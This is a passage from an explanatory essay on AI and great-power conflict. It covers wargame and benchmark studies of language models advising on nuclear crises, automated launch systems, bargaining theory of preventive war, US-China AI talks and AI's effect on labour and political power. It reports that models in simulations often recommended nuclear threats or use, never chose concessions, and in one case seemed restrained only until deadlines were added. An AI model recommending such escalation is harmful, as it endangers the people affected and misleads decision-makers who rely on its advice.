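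Eight of the 30 options were concessions, ranging from a symbolic gesture of restraint to complete surrender, and no model ever chose one. The mildest action any model chose was to return its forces to their pre-crisis positions, which made up 6.9% of choices. Payne suggests that training may have made the models unable to give in, or that they treated any concession as disastrous for their reputation.

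The rules may be a simpler explanation. On each turn, the side that escalated further gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a side that gained enough territory won. A model that made a concession would usually lose territory, and the game had no peace settlement to offer in return. The rules also reduced the effect of threats against cities until one side had used a nuclear weapon, which gave the models a reason to use one. Leaders in a real crisis can trade concessions, and they could lose everything even if they won.

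Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, asked AI models separate questions instead of running a game. The team, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington and the company Scale AI, wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. They varied the country that the model was advising and sometimes added sentences that raised the pressure. They put every version to eight American and Chinese models five times, producing about 380,000 answers. For each escalation question, a model could recommend no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use.

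The share of escalation answers that recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these answers recommended threats, and every model recommended nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers. On average, the models chose a nuclear option 31% of the time when advising North Korea and about 10% when advising the United States. Adding sentences that said the country's survival was in danger and raised the possibility of a nuclear strike had a smaller effect, increasing a model's rate by at most eight percentage points. Some of the difference between countries may be reasonable, since their nuclear doctrines differ.

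The models often gave different answers to the same question. All five answers agreed for only 43% of escalation prompts. For 24%, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Jensen and colleagues used a setting that leaves some randomness in a model's answers, and they shuffled the options each time, so some variation is unsurprising. But an adviser who asked only once would not see the variation. Gemini gave the most consistent answers on escalation, but it also recommended nuclear use most often.

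### What the simulations can say about real advice

Nuclear use looks common in Payne's games and rare in the benchmark partly because Payne counted whole games, while Jensen and colleagues counted single answers. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average. If a model had a 2% chance of choosing nuclear use on each turn, independently of the others, it would have about a 28% chance (1 − 0.98¹⁶) of doing so at least once in 16 turns. That is still far below the 64–86% in the table. The rest of the gap probably comes from the rules of the game, its drastic scenarios, opponents that were also escalating, and a count that included threats.

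Neither study put the same questions to people, so neither can show that models are more dangerous than human advisers. People also sometimes choose nuclear weapons in wargames. Schwartz and Horowitz describe experiments by Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) with military officers, officials and academics. In one scenario, between 11% and 21% of the groups that had a way to hack the enemy's nuclear command system launched a nuclear attack. The scenarios are too different for a direct comparison with the models, but these results make it hard to blame every nuclear choice in a simulation on something peculiar to AI.

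A model that advised a real government would also have a different job. Payne's models played the leaders, but he notes that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions. A government would more likely use one to summarise reports or draft options, working from the government's own instructions and documents, and staff would edit the results. The two studies also don't measure how often a leader would follow the model's advice, which would depend partly on automation bias and partly on whether the advice agreed with what the leader already wanted to do.

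A list of options can influence a decision even if the model recommends none of them. In a small follow-up test, Jensen and colleagues let the models answer "None of the above" and propose something else. The models did so in 12 of 64 escalation answers and 28 of 72 answers on other nuclear questions. Their proposals often combined options or attached conditions, such as diplomacy backed by pressure, and only one of the 40 included anything nuclear. The researchers could match most of the proposals to an option on the original list, so the list had not badly distorted the results. But in a crisis, a condition such as "only if the other side also withdraws" could matter a lot, and a leader choosing from a short list might never see it.

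These studies are more useful as warnings about testing than as forecasts. GPT-5.2 seemed restrained until the scenarios had deadlines, which real nuclear crises tend to have. A government that tested it only in open-ended games would have wrongly concluded that it was restrained. Newer models have since replaced those in both studies and may behave differently, so a government would need to test the exact system it planned to use, many times and under pressure.

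### Would automating a launch make threats more credible?

The Soviet Union went part of the way towards automating the final decision. By most accounts, its Perimeter system, also called Dead Hand, used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory once someone had switched it on. If it found them, it would try to contact the country's leaders. If they did not respond, it would pass launch authority to lower-ranking officers, on the assumption that the leaders were dead. Horowitz notes that experts still disagree about how Perimeter worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it. Perimeter did not use AI, and by the usual account a person would still have been involved in the launch.

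A system like Perimeter could make a mistaken launch less likely, because leaders who know that their country will retaliate even if they are killed have less reason to fire on an uncertain warning. In 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued that the United States might need an automated response system based on AI because new weapons leave so little time to respond, but very few scholars agree. If the automated system misread its sensors, there might be no one in Petrov's position to stop it from starting a nuclear war by accident.

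Automation could also appeal to a government that wanted to threaten others. The economist Thomas Schelling compared nuclear crises to a game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. If one driver visibly throws away the steering wheel, only the other can avoid the crash. Handing the launch decision to a computer might work similarly. A threat to start a nuclear war is hard to believe because carrying it out would be suicidal, but that would not stop a computer unless someone had programmed it to hold back.

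Schwartz and Horowitz tested this idea in three experiments in Britain. Participants read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030, in which President Vladimir Putin threatened to use a nuclear weapon if NATO used missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. In one version people would carry out the threat, and in the other an AI system would launch automatically if Russian sensors detected the NATO attack.

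The first experiment, in 2023, involved 800 members of the public. Those who read about the automated threat put the chance that Russia would carry out its threat about 12 percentage points higher than those who read the other version. They were also more opposed to crossing Putin's line and thought an accidental launch was more likely. The second experiment, with about 1,060 people, left out a sentence stressing that a computer would make the final decision. The automated threat still seemed more credible, but its effect on people's willingness to cross the line was no longer statistically significant.

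The third experiment, in 2024, used the same milder wording with 117 members of the British Parliament. They put the chance of nuclear use at about 39% whether or not the threat was automated, but their support for crossing Putin's line was about nine percentage points lower when they faced an automated threat. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have felt less certain about what a machine would do, or thought that an unprecedented automated threat would make it easier to justify backing down. They conclude that the incentives to automate a launch are real but somewhat limited.

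The incentives may be weaker still outside an experiment. In the scenario, British and American intelligence had confirmed that the system was switched on. A real government would find it hard to prove this to the other side, and automation adds nothing to a threat that the other side thinks is a bluff. If the government did prove it, its own survival would depend on a warning system that might mistake an exercise for an attack. The experiments also measured first reactions to an imagined crisis, not decisions made after days of negotiation and advice.

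### What nuclear powers have promised about human control

France, China, Britain and the United States have said they will keep AI out of key decisions about nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control the use of these weapons. By August 2026, Jensen and colleagues counted seven of the nine nuclear-armed states that had promised some form of human control. The seven were those four countries plus Russia, India and Pakistan, but not Israel or North Korea.

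Human control can mean very different things. A president might decide after several officers had checked the original sensor data and argued about it. An official with a minute left to decide might approve a launch because a computer had reported an attack and recommended a response. A person would make the final decision in both cases. Even Perimeter might count as being under human control by this standard, because officers would still have had to act after the system gave them authority to launch.

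A promise about the decision to use nuclear weapons also leaves open what AI may do beforehand, such as detecting launches, summarising the situation for a leader or listing the options. It doesn't settle how long a person must have to think, or whether they need evidence that no AI system has processed. It also leaves out conventional weapons that could start a nuclear crisis. Rivals would struggle to check even a more precise promise, because letting each other inspect their command systems would expose secrets that might help an attacker.

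More modest agreements might fill some of these gaps. Horowitz suggests that states could agree to keep people involved in early warning, which would protect the role Petrov played. He also proposes an agreement on incidents involving autonomous weapons, modelled on the Cold War agreement on incidents at sea, so that states could share information about the systems they deploy. Sixty countries have endorsed a broader declaration on the responsible military use of AI. These measures would require little trust between governments, as long as they share an interest in avoiding war.

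That interest may not be enough for a state that doubts its weapons would survive a first strike. Horowitz argues that the more confident a state is in its ability to retaliate, the less likely it is to take dangerous risks with AI in its nuclear forces. North Korea, with its small arsenal, probably has more reason for doubt than most of the states that have promised human control.

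## Could an AI-driven shift of power cause a great-power war?

Even if a state trusts its nuclear weapons to survive an attack, it may expect to do worse in every later dispute with a rival if AI is making that rival richer and strengthening its conventional forces. The state's leaders might then consider a preventive war, begun now to avoid facing a stronger opponent later. This is the main danger in the second of Dafoe's five routes. Dafoe also expected AI to cause wider turbulence among countries, companies and social groups, in which trust declines and some of them gamble on seizing an advantage.

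### Why states fight when they could bargain

Wars are puzzling because they destroy things that the two sides could have divided between them. *Rationalist explanations for war* (Fearon, 1995) gives the example of two states dividing $100. Each can pay $20 to fight for an even chance of winning the whole sum, so fighting is worth $30 to each on average. Any split that gives each more than $30 is better for both than fighting. If one state were stronger, it could demand a larger share, but both would still prefer some splits to war.

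An expected shift of power doesn't by itself explain why rational states would go to war. Fearon pointed out that a rising state has good reason to avoid an attack while it is weak, so it could offer its declining rival concessions, now and later, that are worth more to the rival than a war. He found two main reasons why rational states might still fail to agree. Each may hide how strong or determined it is, so the other misjudges what it would accept. Or they may face a commitment problem, in which one side cannot credibly promise to keep a bargain once it grows stronger, because no world government exists to enforce the promise.

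The political scientist Robert Powell developed the second explanation in a 1999 book, *In the Shadow of Power*, and a later article, *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006). Powell argued in the article that hidden information gives an odd account of some wars. In the 1930s, Britain and France were unsure what Hitler wanted and made growing concessions to him. If uncertainty had been the whole problem, learning more should have made war less likely. Instead, war became more likely after Germany occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia and Britain grew more confident that it faced an opponent it was unwilling to satisfy.

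### A two-period example

Suppose, with invented numbers, that two states divide a prize worth 1 in each of two periods. If they fight in the first period, the winner takes the whole prize in both. The declining state would win that war with probability 0.7 and, win or lose, would suffer damage worth 0.1. It values the second period at 0.9 times the first. Fighting now is therefore worth 0.7 × (1 + 0.9) − 0.1 = 1.23 to the declining state.

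To prevent the war, the rising state can give the declining state the entire prize in the first period. In the second period, it will concede only what the declining state could get by fighting then, which is the declining state's new chance of winning minus the cost of 0.1.

| | Chance of winning falls by 0.2 | Chance of winning falls by 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning in the second period | 0.5 | 0.3 |
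| Share of the prize in the second period | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Most that peace can offer | 1 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 1.36 | 1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 1.18 |
| Value of fighting now | 1.23 | 1.23 |

Only the larger fall leads to war. The rising state would be willing to promise the other state a second-period share of 0.3 instead of 0.2, enough to prevent the attack. But once it had grown stronger, it would have no reason to keep that promise. Both sides can see this in advance, so sharing more information would not help them.

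The result depends on how the two sides would bargain later. The example assumes that the rising state keeps the whole joint gain from avoiding a second-period war. If that war would reduce each side's payoff by 0.1 and the declining state received the whole gain instead, it would get 0.4 even after the larger fall, and it would not attack.

Powell's general rule is that bargaining breaks down when power shifts by more in one period than the two sides would save by not fighting. A gradual shift of the same total size may be harmless, because the rising state can adjust its concessions. When the states are patient and the game has no last period, even fairly small sudden shifts can be dangerous. If war would destroy a tenth of the prize, a sudden and lasting fall of a little over 11 percentage points in one state's chance of winning is enough to make bargaining break down.

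### How nuclear retaliation changes the calculation

In the two-period example, even a state that expected no chance of winning later could receive the whole first-period prize, worth 1. Fighting now would be worth 1.33 minus the losses from war, so once those losses exceed 0.33, no shift of power makes an attack worthwhile. Similarly, in Powell's longer game, no shift is large enough to justify an attack once war would destroy half of the prize.

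Losses in a nuclear war would be far greater than that, so this route to war requires leaders to be very confident that they can avoid nuclear retaliation. Suppose a leader puts the losses from a conventional war at 0.1 and those from nuclear retaliation at 10, ten times the prize. Even a 2.3% chance of retaliation would raise the expected loss to 0.33. Finding nearly all of a rival's launchers and submarines would be hard, as the earlier evidence on disarming strikes showed.

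Nuclear weapons also limit how much a declining state has to fear. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Fearon argued that a state without artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually defined as a system that can match or exceed people across a broad range of tasks, would still be dangerous to invade if it could destroy some of the attacker's cities. This would hold even if the attacker had swarms of AGI-controlled drones. The weaker state's share of the prize in the second period would not fall to zero, at least on matters it considered vital.

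This reassurance is weaker for wars that leaders expect to contain. Taiwan, for example, has no nuclear weapons. If the Chinese or American government expected AI to shift the balance of power around the island against it, it might see a reason to act early, and might believe that neither side would use nuclear weapons. The expected losses from such a war could seem below the limit even if the real risk of escalation put them well above it.

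### Offence, defence and chips

AI could also make war more likely by making attack easier than defence. In a 1978 article, *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, the political scientist Robert Jervis explained how the steps one state takes to protect itself can make another feel less safe. The problem is worst when attackers have the advantage and when nobody can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones.

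Powell showed that an advantage for the attacker creates the same commitment problem as a rising rival, because a state that waits lets the other side strike first. Suppose again that war destroys a tenth of the prize. If two evenly matched states would each win 56% of the wars they started, attacking would be worth 0.504 of the prize to each, so together they would need more than the whole prize to prefer peace.

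It isn't clear whether AI will favour attackers or defenders. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argued that the answer can change as both sides invest more. Suppose, for example, that an attacker and a defender both use software to search a network with ten security flaws, and each has the same chance of finding any one of them. If that chance is 10%, the attacker has a 61% chance of finding at least one flaw that the defender has missed. At 50% this rises to 94%, but at 99% it falls to about 10%, because the defender has repaired almost everything. These numbers are invented, and they depend on defenders repairing flaws as soon as they find them.

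AI does badly on Jervis's other condition. In the same 2025 volume, Vaynman and Volpe write that civilian and military uses of AI are often functionally identical, so inspectors would need access to both military and commercial secrets. They propose that leading states and companies form a cartel that requires military systems to have distinct hardware, watermarks or other visible differences. Such differences would make a rival's preparations easier to interpret, though a state planning to break the rules would have a strong incentive to make its military systems look civilian.

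Selling advanced computer chips to a rival raises a related difficulty, because the chips could make that rival stronger in later bargaining. Powell compares such concessions to strategic territory, such as the Golan Heights in 1967. Concessions of this kind need not cause war if each one changes the balance of power only slightly, but one that produces a sudden jump in power is dangerous. In KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), President Donald Trump says he wants to sell China only "older chips", but acknowledges that China could make its own if the United States refused to sell.

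### What the history of rising powers can show

In the best-known historical count, *Destined for War* (2017), the political scientist Graham Allison examined 16 cases from the past 500 years in which a rising power challenged a ruling one, and found that 12 ended in war. He called the danger Thucydides's Trap, after the Greek historian who blamed the war between Athens and Sparta on Spartan fear of Athenian growth.

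Critics such as Steve Chan, in *Thucydides's Trap?* (2020), dispute how Allison chose and interpreted his cases. For the First World War, for example, Allison treats Germany as the rising power and Britain as the ruling one, but German leaders also feared the growth of Russia. On that reading, Germany was declining relative to Russia and had a motive for preventive war. The case may still support the idea of a commitment problem, but between Germany and Russia rather than between Germany and Britain, the rivalry Allison counted.

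Some large shifts passed without war. From 1945 to 1949 the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons and knew that the Soviet Union would eventually build them. Some prominent Americans called for a preventive attack, but the government never launched one. The Cold War is one of Allison's four peaceful cases and the only one of his 16 cases in which both rivals had large nuclear arsenals.

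Twelve wars in 16 cases therefore don't imply a 75% chance of war between the United States and China. Even if the list of cases were perfect, whether a particular crisis ended in war would depend a lot on chance. Erik Gartzke argued in *War Is in the Error Term* (1999) that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient. He compared explaining why one particular crisis ended in war to explaining why a tossed coin came up heads.

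### Would an AI lead be large, fast and visible enough?

An online essay, *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, applies Fearon's 1995 argument to a race for superintelligence. It finds a significant risk that a state would attack before its rival developed superintelligence, especially because of the commitment problem. For this to happen, the expected lead would have to be large and arrive quickly, and the state falling behind would have to foresee it while it could still act.

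Fearon doubts that the lead would be large enough in military terms. In his 2025 chapter, he imagines several AGI capabilities and how a nuclear state might respond to each. For example, if AGI produced a perfect missile defence, the other side could smuggle small nuclear weapons into the country along drug-trafficking routes. He admits he has no answer to an AGI that could brainwash a country's leaders. His broader objection is that no policy can be shown to work if one may imagine any capability at all. He is more worried about AGI helping terrorists obtain biological and chemical weapons.

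His argument is strongest for invasions of nuclear-armed states. A large lead in AI might still bring great advantages in trade, spying or disputes over other countries. But a state that expected to lose out in only some of these areas would have much less reason to risk its cities than one that expected to be conquered.

Jeffrey Ding gives a reason to doubt that the shift would be fast. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that technologies with many uses, such as electricity, change the balance of power when they spread through a whole economy, and that inventing them first or dominating the industry that makes them matters less. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led in chemicals, but the United States was better at spreading machine-based manufacturing across many industries and became the leading economy. A century later, Japan excelled in electronics but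 did not overtake the United States, which put computers to wider use.

Ding attributes much of the difference to education and institutions that train large numbers of ordinary engineers, and these take a long time to build. If AI follows the same pattern, power would shift over decades and states would have time to renegotiate. A company's breakthrough would not give its country a decisive advantage the next year. But Ding's cases are few, and software can spread faster than factories. A government might also need only a handful of experts to use a new cyberweapon, even if the rest of the economy changed slowly.

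Forecasts of AI progress differ widely. In the 2025 volume, Miles Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. Sarah Kreps assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away. Brundage's forecast leaves much less time for bargaining than Kreps's, although he also expected some technically possible uses to take longer to spread.

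How much a state fears a rival depends on what it can see, and progress in AI is hard to observe. Kreps notes that much of it is in data, private code and computing clusters, so there is nothing to count as there is with missiles. Karl Mueller stresses in his chapter that leaders act on what they believe a rival can do, so they might attack over a lead that doesn't exist.

Uncertainty can also deter a declining state from attacking. In the two-period example, the state might not know whether its chance of winning will fall by 0.4 or 0.2. Peace is worth 1.18 if it falls by 0.4 and 1.36 if it falls by 0.2, while fighting is worth 1.23. Fighting is therefore better on average only if the state thinks the larger fall is more than 72% likely. A few alarming intelligence reports might not make it that confident. If conclusive evidence came only after the rival had gained its advantage, it would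 be too late for a preventive war.

### Deterrence by threat of sabotage

A state that does not dare start a war might attack its rival's AI project instead. In the example with the larger fall, sabotage that kept the declining state's chance of winning at 0.7 would raise its second-period share from 0.2 to 0.6, a gain worth 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 in the first period. Sabotage would be worthwhile if the state expected to lose less than that from it, including through retaliation, and the state might expect to lose much less from sabotage than from war.

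*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang, tries to turn this temptation into a form of deterrence called mutual assured AI malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If one state tried to dominate through superintelligence, its rivals could respond with covert sabotage, cyberattacks or, in the extreme, physical strikes on data centres. No state would make the attempt, because it would expect this response. The three think that major powers are already in roughly this position, and they recommend making it more stable, for example by agreeing on the steps of escalation and building data centres away from cities.

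Soon after the proposal appeared, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND questioned its comparison with nuclear deterrence in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025). A nuclear attack is an obvious event that a state can threaten to retaliate against, but a bid for AI dominance might look like ordinary commercial research until very late. Jason Ross Arnold made a similar point in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). A state with a low threshold for attacking could strike a harmless project, while one that waited for proof might act too late.

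The threat of sabotage, which is supposed to restrain AI projects, also depends on those projects staying vulnerable. Mueller's chapter lists ways a state could discourage attacks on its projects. It could harden, hide or duplicate its facilities, threaten to retaliate, or reassure its rivals by opening its work to them or sharing the technology. Hardening and hiding would weaken the threat of sabotage. The threat of retaliation is less convincing when the victim can't tell who was responsible, as may happen with a cyberattack or an assassination.

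States have attacked weapons programmes before. In 1981 Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor, but Iraq had no nuclear weapons to respond with. An attack on a data centre in the United States or China would carry a much greater risk of escalation. Sabotage is probably a more realistic result of AI competition than a preventive war, and its main danger is that it could lead to a war neither side planned.

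Brundage suggests a narrower use of threats. States would first agree on safety and security standards and ways to check compliance. They would then respond to violations with steps that could begin with trade restrictions and end with military action. Governments would know what conduct would provoke an attack, which might be unclear under a general threat against anyone who got too far ahead. But rivals would have to agree on the rules and accept inspections of some of their most valuable technology.

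### Could faster development make war less likely?

Kreps argues that the greatest danger is a long period before AGI when states know that something important is coming but can't tell how close their rivals are. She compares it to the early nuclear era, when the United States and the Soviet Union went through repeated crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Kreps thinks governments would have less time and less reason to misjudge each other if development were quicker and open enough for them to follow.

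She also expects AGI to help. Governments could use it to simulate how a rival would interpret a blockade or how sanctions would affect an economy. Each country could keep its own system, as long as the systems shared some assumptions and formats. Even partial agreement about the likely consequences of an action could give diplomats a basis for negotiation.

Kreps acknowledges serious problems with this plan. A state that reveals its progress while its rival hides may put itself at a disadvantage, and leaders who trust a flawed simulation could escalate by mistake. She suggests that tracking computing power and energy use could reveal enough about progress without intrusive inspections.

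Her argument addresses wars caused by misunderstanding. It is much weaker against the commitment problem, which can lead to war even when both sides fully know each other's strength. Openness might calm a state that had overestimated its rival, but it could also confirm that the rival was about to pull ahead. A faster shift makes the commitment problem worse, because two years leave less room for bargaining than twenty. Brundage adds that a faster race would encourage developers to cut corners on safety. The case for openness therefore seems better than the case for acceleration.

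### American and Chinese talks on AI since September 2026

The United States and China have begun to talk about AI, mostly about accidents and misunderstandings. They held their first AI dialogue on 24 September (Roytburg, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, 2026). Around Xi Jinping's visit to Washington that week, both governments announced a further exchange for November and a direct channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical texts from the two sides, though the White House calls AI "super intelligence". The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026).

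On 10 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the US and China to compare ways of testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also quotes him as saying that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". An incident channel could help with this. If a Chinese data centre failed during a crisis, the American government could use the channel to deny sabotage, though Chinese officials might not believe the denial.

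Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. That would be much broader than the 2024 agreement between Biden and Xi, which covered only nuclear weapons. But no written statement from the meeting included the new agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance, as TechRadar noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Trump also announced "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's report gave no details of their content or timing. It is unclear whether officials held the promised November exchange separately from the leaders' meeting.

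None of this limits how far either country may pull ahead or what it may do with a lead. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. Such controls may preserve an American advantage, but they also give China more reason to fear how the United States would use it.

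An agreement to limit one country's lead in AI would need a way to detect cheating. Brundage thinks this is possible for the most advanced systems because a chip can do only so many calculations a second and relatively few companies make the best chips. Inspectors could ask each country to report how it had used its large computing clusters, then look for clusters it had left out. He warns that comparable methods for nuclear arms control took years of research and negotiation.

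## If AI replaces human labour, do people lose political power as well?

AI could also shift power within a country from workers to whoever owns or controls the machines. The third of Dafoe's routes begins with this shift. The argument combines an economic claim, that AI will displace workers on a large scale, with a political claim, that displaced workers will lose their influence over the state. Either claim could be true without the other. People without jobs might keep their votes, and people in many dictatorships have jobs but no say in government.

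### When automation lowers labour's share

Economists often analyse automation with a model by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, summarised in *Automation and new tasks* (2019). In the model, production is a set of tasks, each done by workers or machines, whichever is cheaper. When machines take over a task, they displace the people who did it. But cheaper production also makes the economy richer, which raises demand for the tasks that people still do. New technology can also create tasks. Computers, for example, took over much office arithmetic but created work for programmers.

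In the simplest version, every task receives the same share of total spending. If people do 60 of 100 tasks, the labour share (the part of national income paid to workers) is 60%. Suppose machines then take over ten of those 60 tasks. The table uses invented numbers, starting with total output of 100 and total wages of 60.

| What happens | Labour share | Total output | Total wages |
|---|---|---|---|
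| Output rises 5% | 50% | 105 | 52.5 |
| Output rises 20% | 50% | 120 | 60 |
| Output rises 40% | 50% | 140 | 70 |
| Output rises 20% and people gain ten new tasks, which replace old ones | 60% | 120 | 72 |

In this version the labour share falls whenever machines take over tasks faster than people gain new ones. Wages fall only if output grows too little to make up for the smaller share. Workers can therefore become richer while their share of the economy shrinks.

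The real economy is more complicated, because spending also shifts between tasks. If machines do most things cheaply but still need people for a few essential steps, those people may earn a lot until machines can do those steps too. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) includes a simplified projection in which wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete, so rising wages would not prove that workers were safe.

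When machines replaced workers in the past, new tasks that machines could not do created other work for people. An AI system that learned new tasks as quickly as people did would remove that protection. People might still keep some work if computing power were scarce and better used elsewhere, but that work might not pay enough to live on.

Large falls in the labour share have so far only been forecast. In the most extreme of three scenarios published by the AI company Anthropic, the American labour share falls from 60% to 45% by 2030, according to Truthdig's *Do Androids Dream of Electric Layoffs?*. Anthropic had a commercial interest in such forecasts, because it was preparing to sell shares to investors on the promise that its systems could do a great deal of paid work. Even a fall that large need not make workers poorer, since total wages would still rise by half if output doubled over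 the same period.

### Jobs and hiring in 2026

The best-known evidence that AI is already displacing workers comes from the payroll company ADP. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used its records to follow between 3.5 and 5 million American employees a month. They sorted occupations into five groups by how far language models could take over their tasks. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed groups was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other three (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81).

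The gap came from less hiring, not from more people losing or leaving jobs. Experienced workers in the same occupations showed no comparable gap. Among young workers, employment fell most in occupations where people mainly used AI to do tasks for them rather than to help them with their work. These findings are consistent with AI replacing the routine work that firms used to give beginners. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive, and they found no widespread job losses. Total employment in their sample rose by about 6%, and by about 4% even in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

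They also report several reasons for caution. Exposed occupations employ more graduates, and adjusting for this cuts the estimated gap between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations from 18 percentage points to nine. Young people's employment in exposed occupations also rose sharply early in the pandemic and was already falling before ChatGPT's release, though it has since dropped well below its old level. The payroll data come from ADP's clients, which are not typical employers. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was about 13 points in these data but only about two in a large national survey, too small to distinguish from zero.

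Remote work may explain much of the fall in junior hiring that looks like an effect of AI. Beginners are harder to supervise and learn more slowly when their colleagues are elsewhere, so remote work makes them less attractive to hire. The jobs that people can do from home are also largely the ones that AI can help with. *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) examined 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia up to 2025. Exposure to AI and suitability for remote work, when analysed separately, each predicted a fall in the share of new hires who were juniors. When they were analysed together, the effect of remote work remained, while that of AI shrank sharply and often disappeared.

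The timing helps Lambert and Schindler's case. Junior hiring began to decline about six months before ChatGPT's release, as the Harvard economist David Deming points out in OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder to get a* (2026). Brynjolfsson and colleagues replied by applying Lambert and Schindler's method to the payroll data as closely as they could, and AI exposure still predicted fewer young people among new hires. The disagreement may therefore come from the data. Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job advertisements, which can miss or misclassify workers, while the payroll sample leans towards large firms.

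Government data have not settled the dispute. *You're (not) Hired*, a working paper from the US Census Bureau, found that employment of 22- to 24-year-olds fell by 12% in the combinations of industry and state most exposed to AI in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release. But hiring dropped immediately, which is surprisingly fast given that few firms had yet built the technology into their work. *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak, 2026) found that unemployment had risen more in exposed occupations since late 2022 because people in them were taking longer to find new jobs.

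Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for a jump in graduate unemployment in the summer of 2026, perhaps the first year when enough workplaces used AI for one to appear. They found no jump compared with earlier summers, and no significant rise relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. Their results don't necessarily contradict the payroll study, because a graduate who gives up on software and works in a restaurant is not working in an occupation exposed to AI but is not unemployed either.

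Employers rarely blame AI for job cuts. Infobae's *Goldman Sachs contó 208.000 despidos en Estados Unidos* (2026) reports a survey of more than 8,000 employers in 13 countries by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. In the past year, 11% of the firms using AI had cut staff and 39% had added staff, while 12% of the firms not using AI had cut staff. Of the AI-using firms that had made cuts, only 9% said AI was an important reason, which is about 1% of all the firms using AI. Growing firms may be more likely to adopt AI, so the survey can't show that AI creates jobs.

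Adoption is also incomplete. The share of American businesses using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to Census Bureau figures in the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026). *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) notes that the bureau changed its question in November 2025, which makes comparisons with older figures risky. Use by individual workers is higher, at nearly half in surveys that Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite, but this includes tasks such as improving an email with a chatbot, which don't amount to automating a job.

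Young people have probably found it harder to enter some occupations exposed to AI, and AI may be part of the reason. None of these studies has found economy-wide displacement or shown that AI has lowered the labour share. But they measure what firms did with earlier systems, so they can't rule out much larger effects from more capable ones.

### Why rulers share power

The argument that people would lose political power starts from the idea that governments listen to people partly because they need them. Rulers have depended on ordinary people to produce goods, pay taxes and fight. Dafoe writes in his handbook chapter that the past two centuries favoured workers and liberal institutions, arguably because both complemented new technologies economically and militarily. If machines replaced workers and soldiers, that advantage might disappear.

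Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson give a more precise account in *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2006). When the poor threaten to revolt, a ruling elite can repress them, promise them money or give them the vote. A promise of money is hard to believe, because the elite can break it once the threat has passed. The vote makes the promise more credible by giving citizens a say over future taxes. This resembles the commitment problem between a rising state and its rival, except that both sides live in the same country.

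As an invented example, suppose an elite earns 100 and would pay 30 in taxes if it shared power. Repression would cost it 5 for soldiers and police, plus any income lost to strikes. If a general strike stopped 40% of its income, repression would cost 45, so sharing power would be cheaper. If machines kept most businesses running and a strike stopped only 10%, repression would cost 15, and the elite would prefer it even though people wanted a share of power just as much as before.

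Labour's share of national income doesn't measure how much damage a strike could do. If the machines depended on a few thousand electricians, workers might receive only a fifth of national income and still be able to stop nearly everything. Those electricians would have great bargaining power, but they might use it only for themselves.

Carles Boix's *Democracy and Redistribution* (2003) argues that inequality also affects whether elites accept democracy. The more unequal a country is, the more the rich stand to lose if the poor can vote to tax them. The rich have less to fear when they can easily move their wealth abroad, because voters then have reason to keep taxes low. If AI concentrated ownership in a few hands, the elite could therefore have more to lose from democracy and find it easier to do without.

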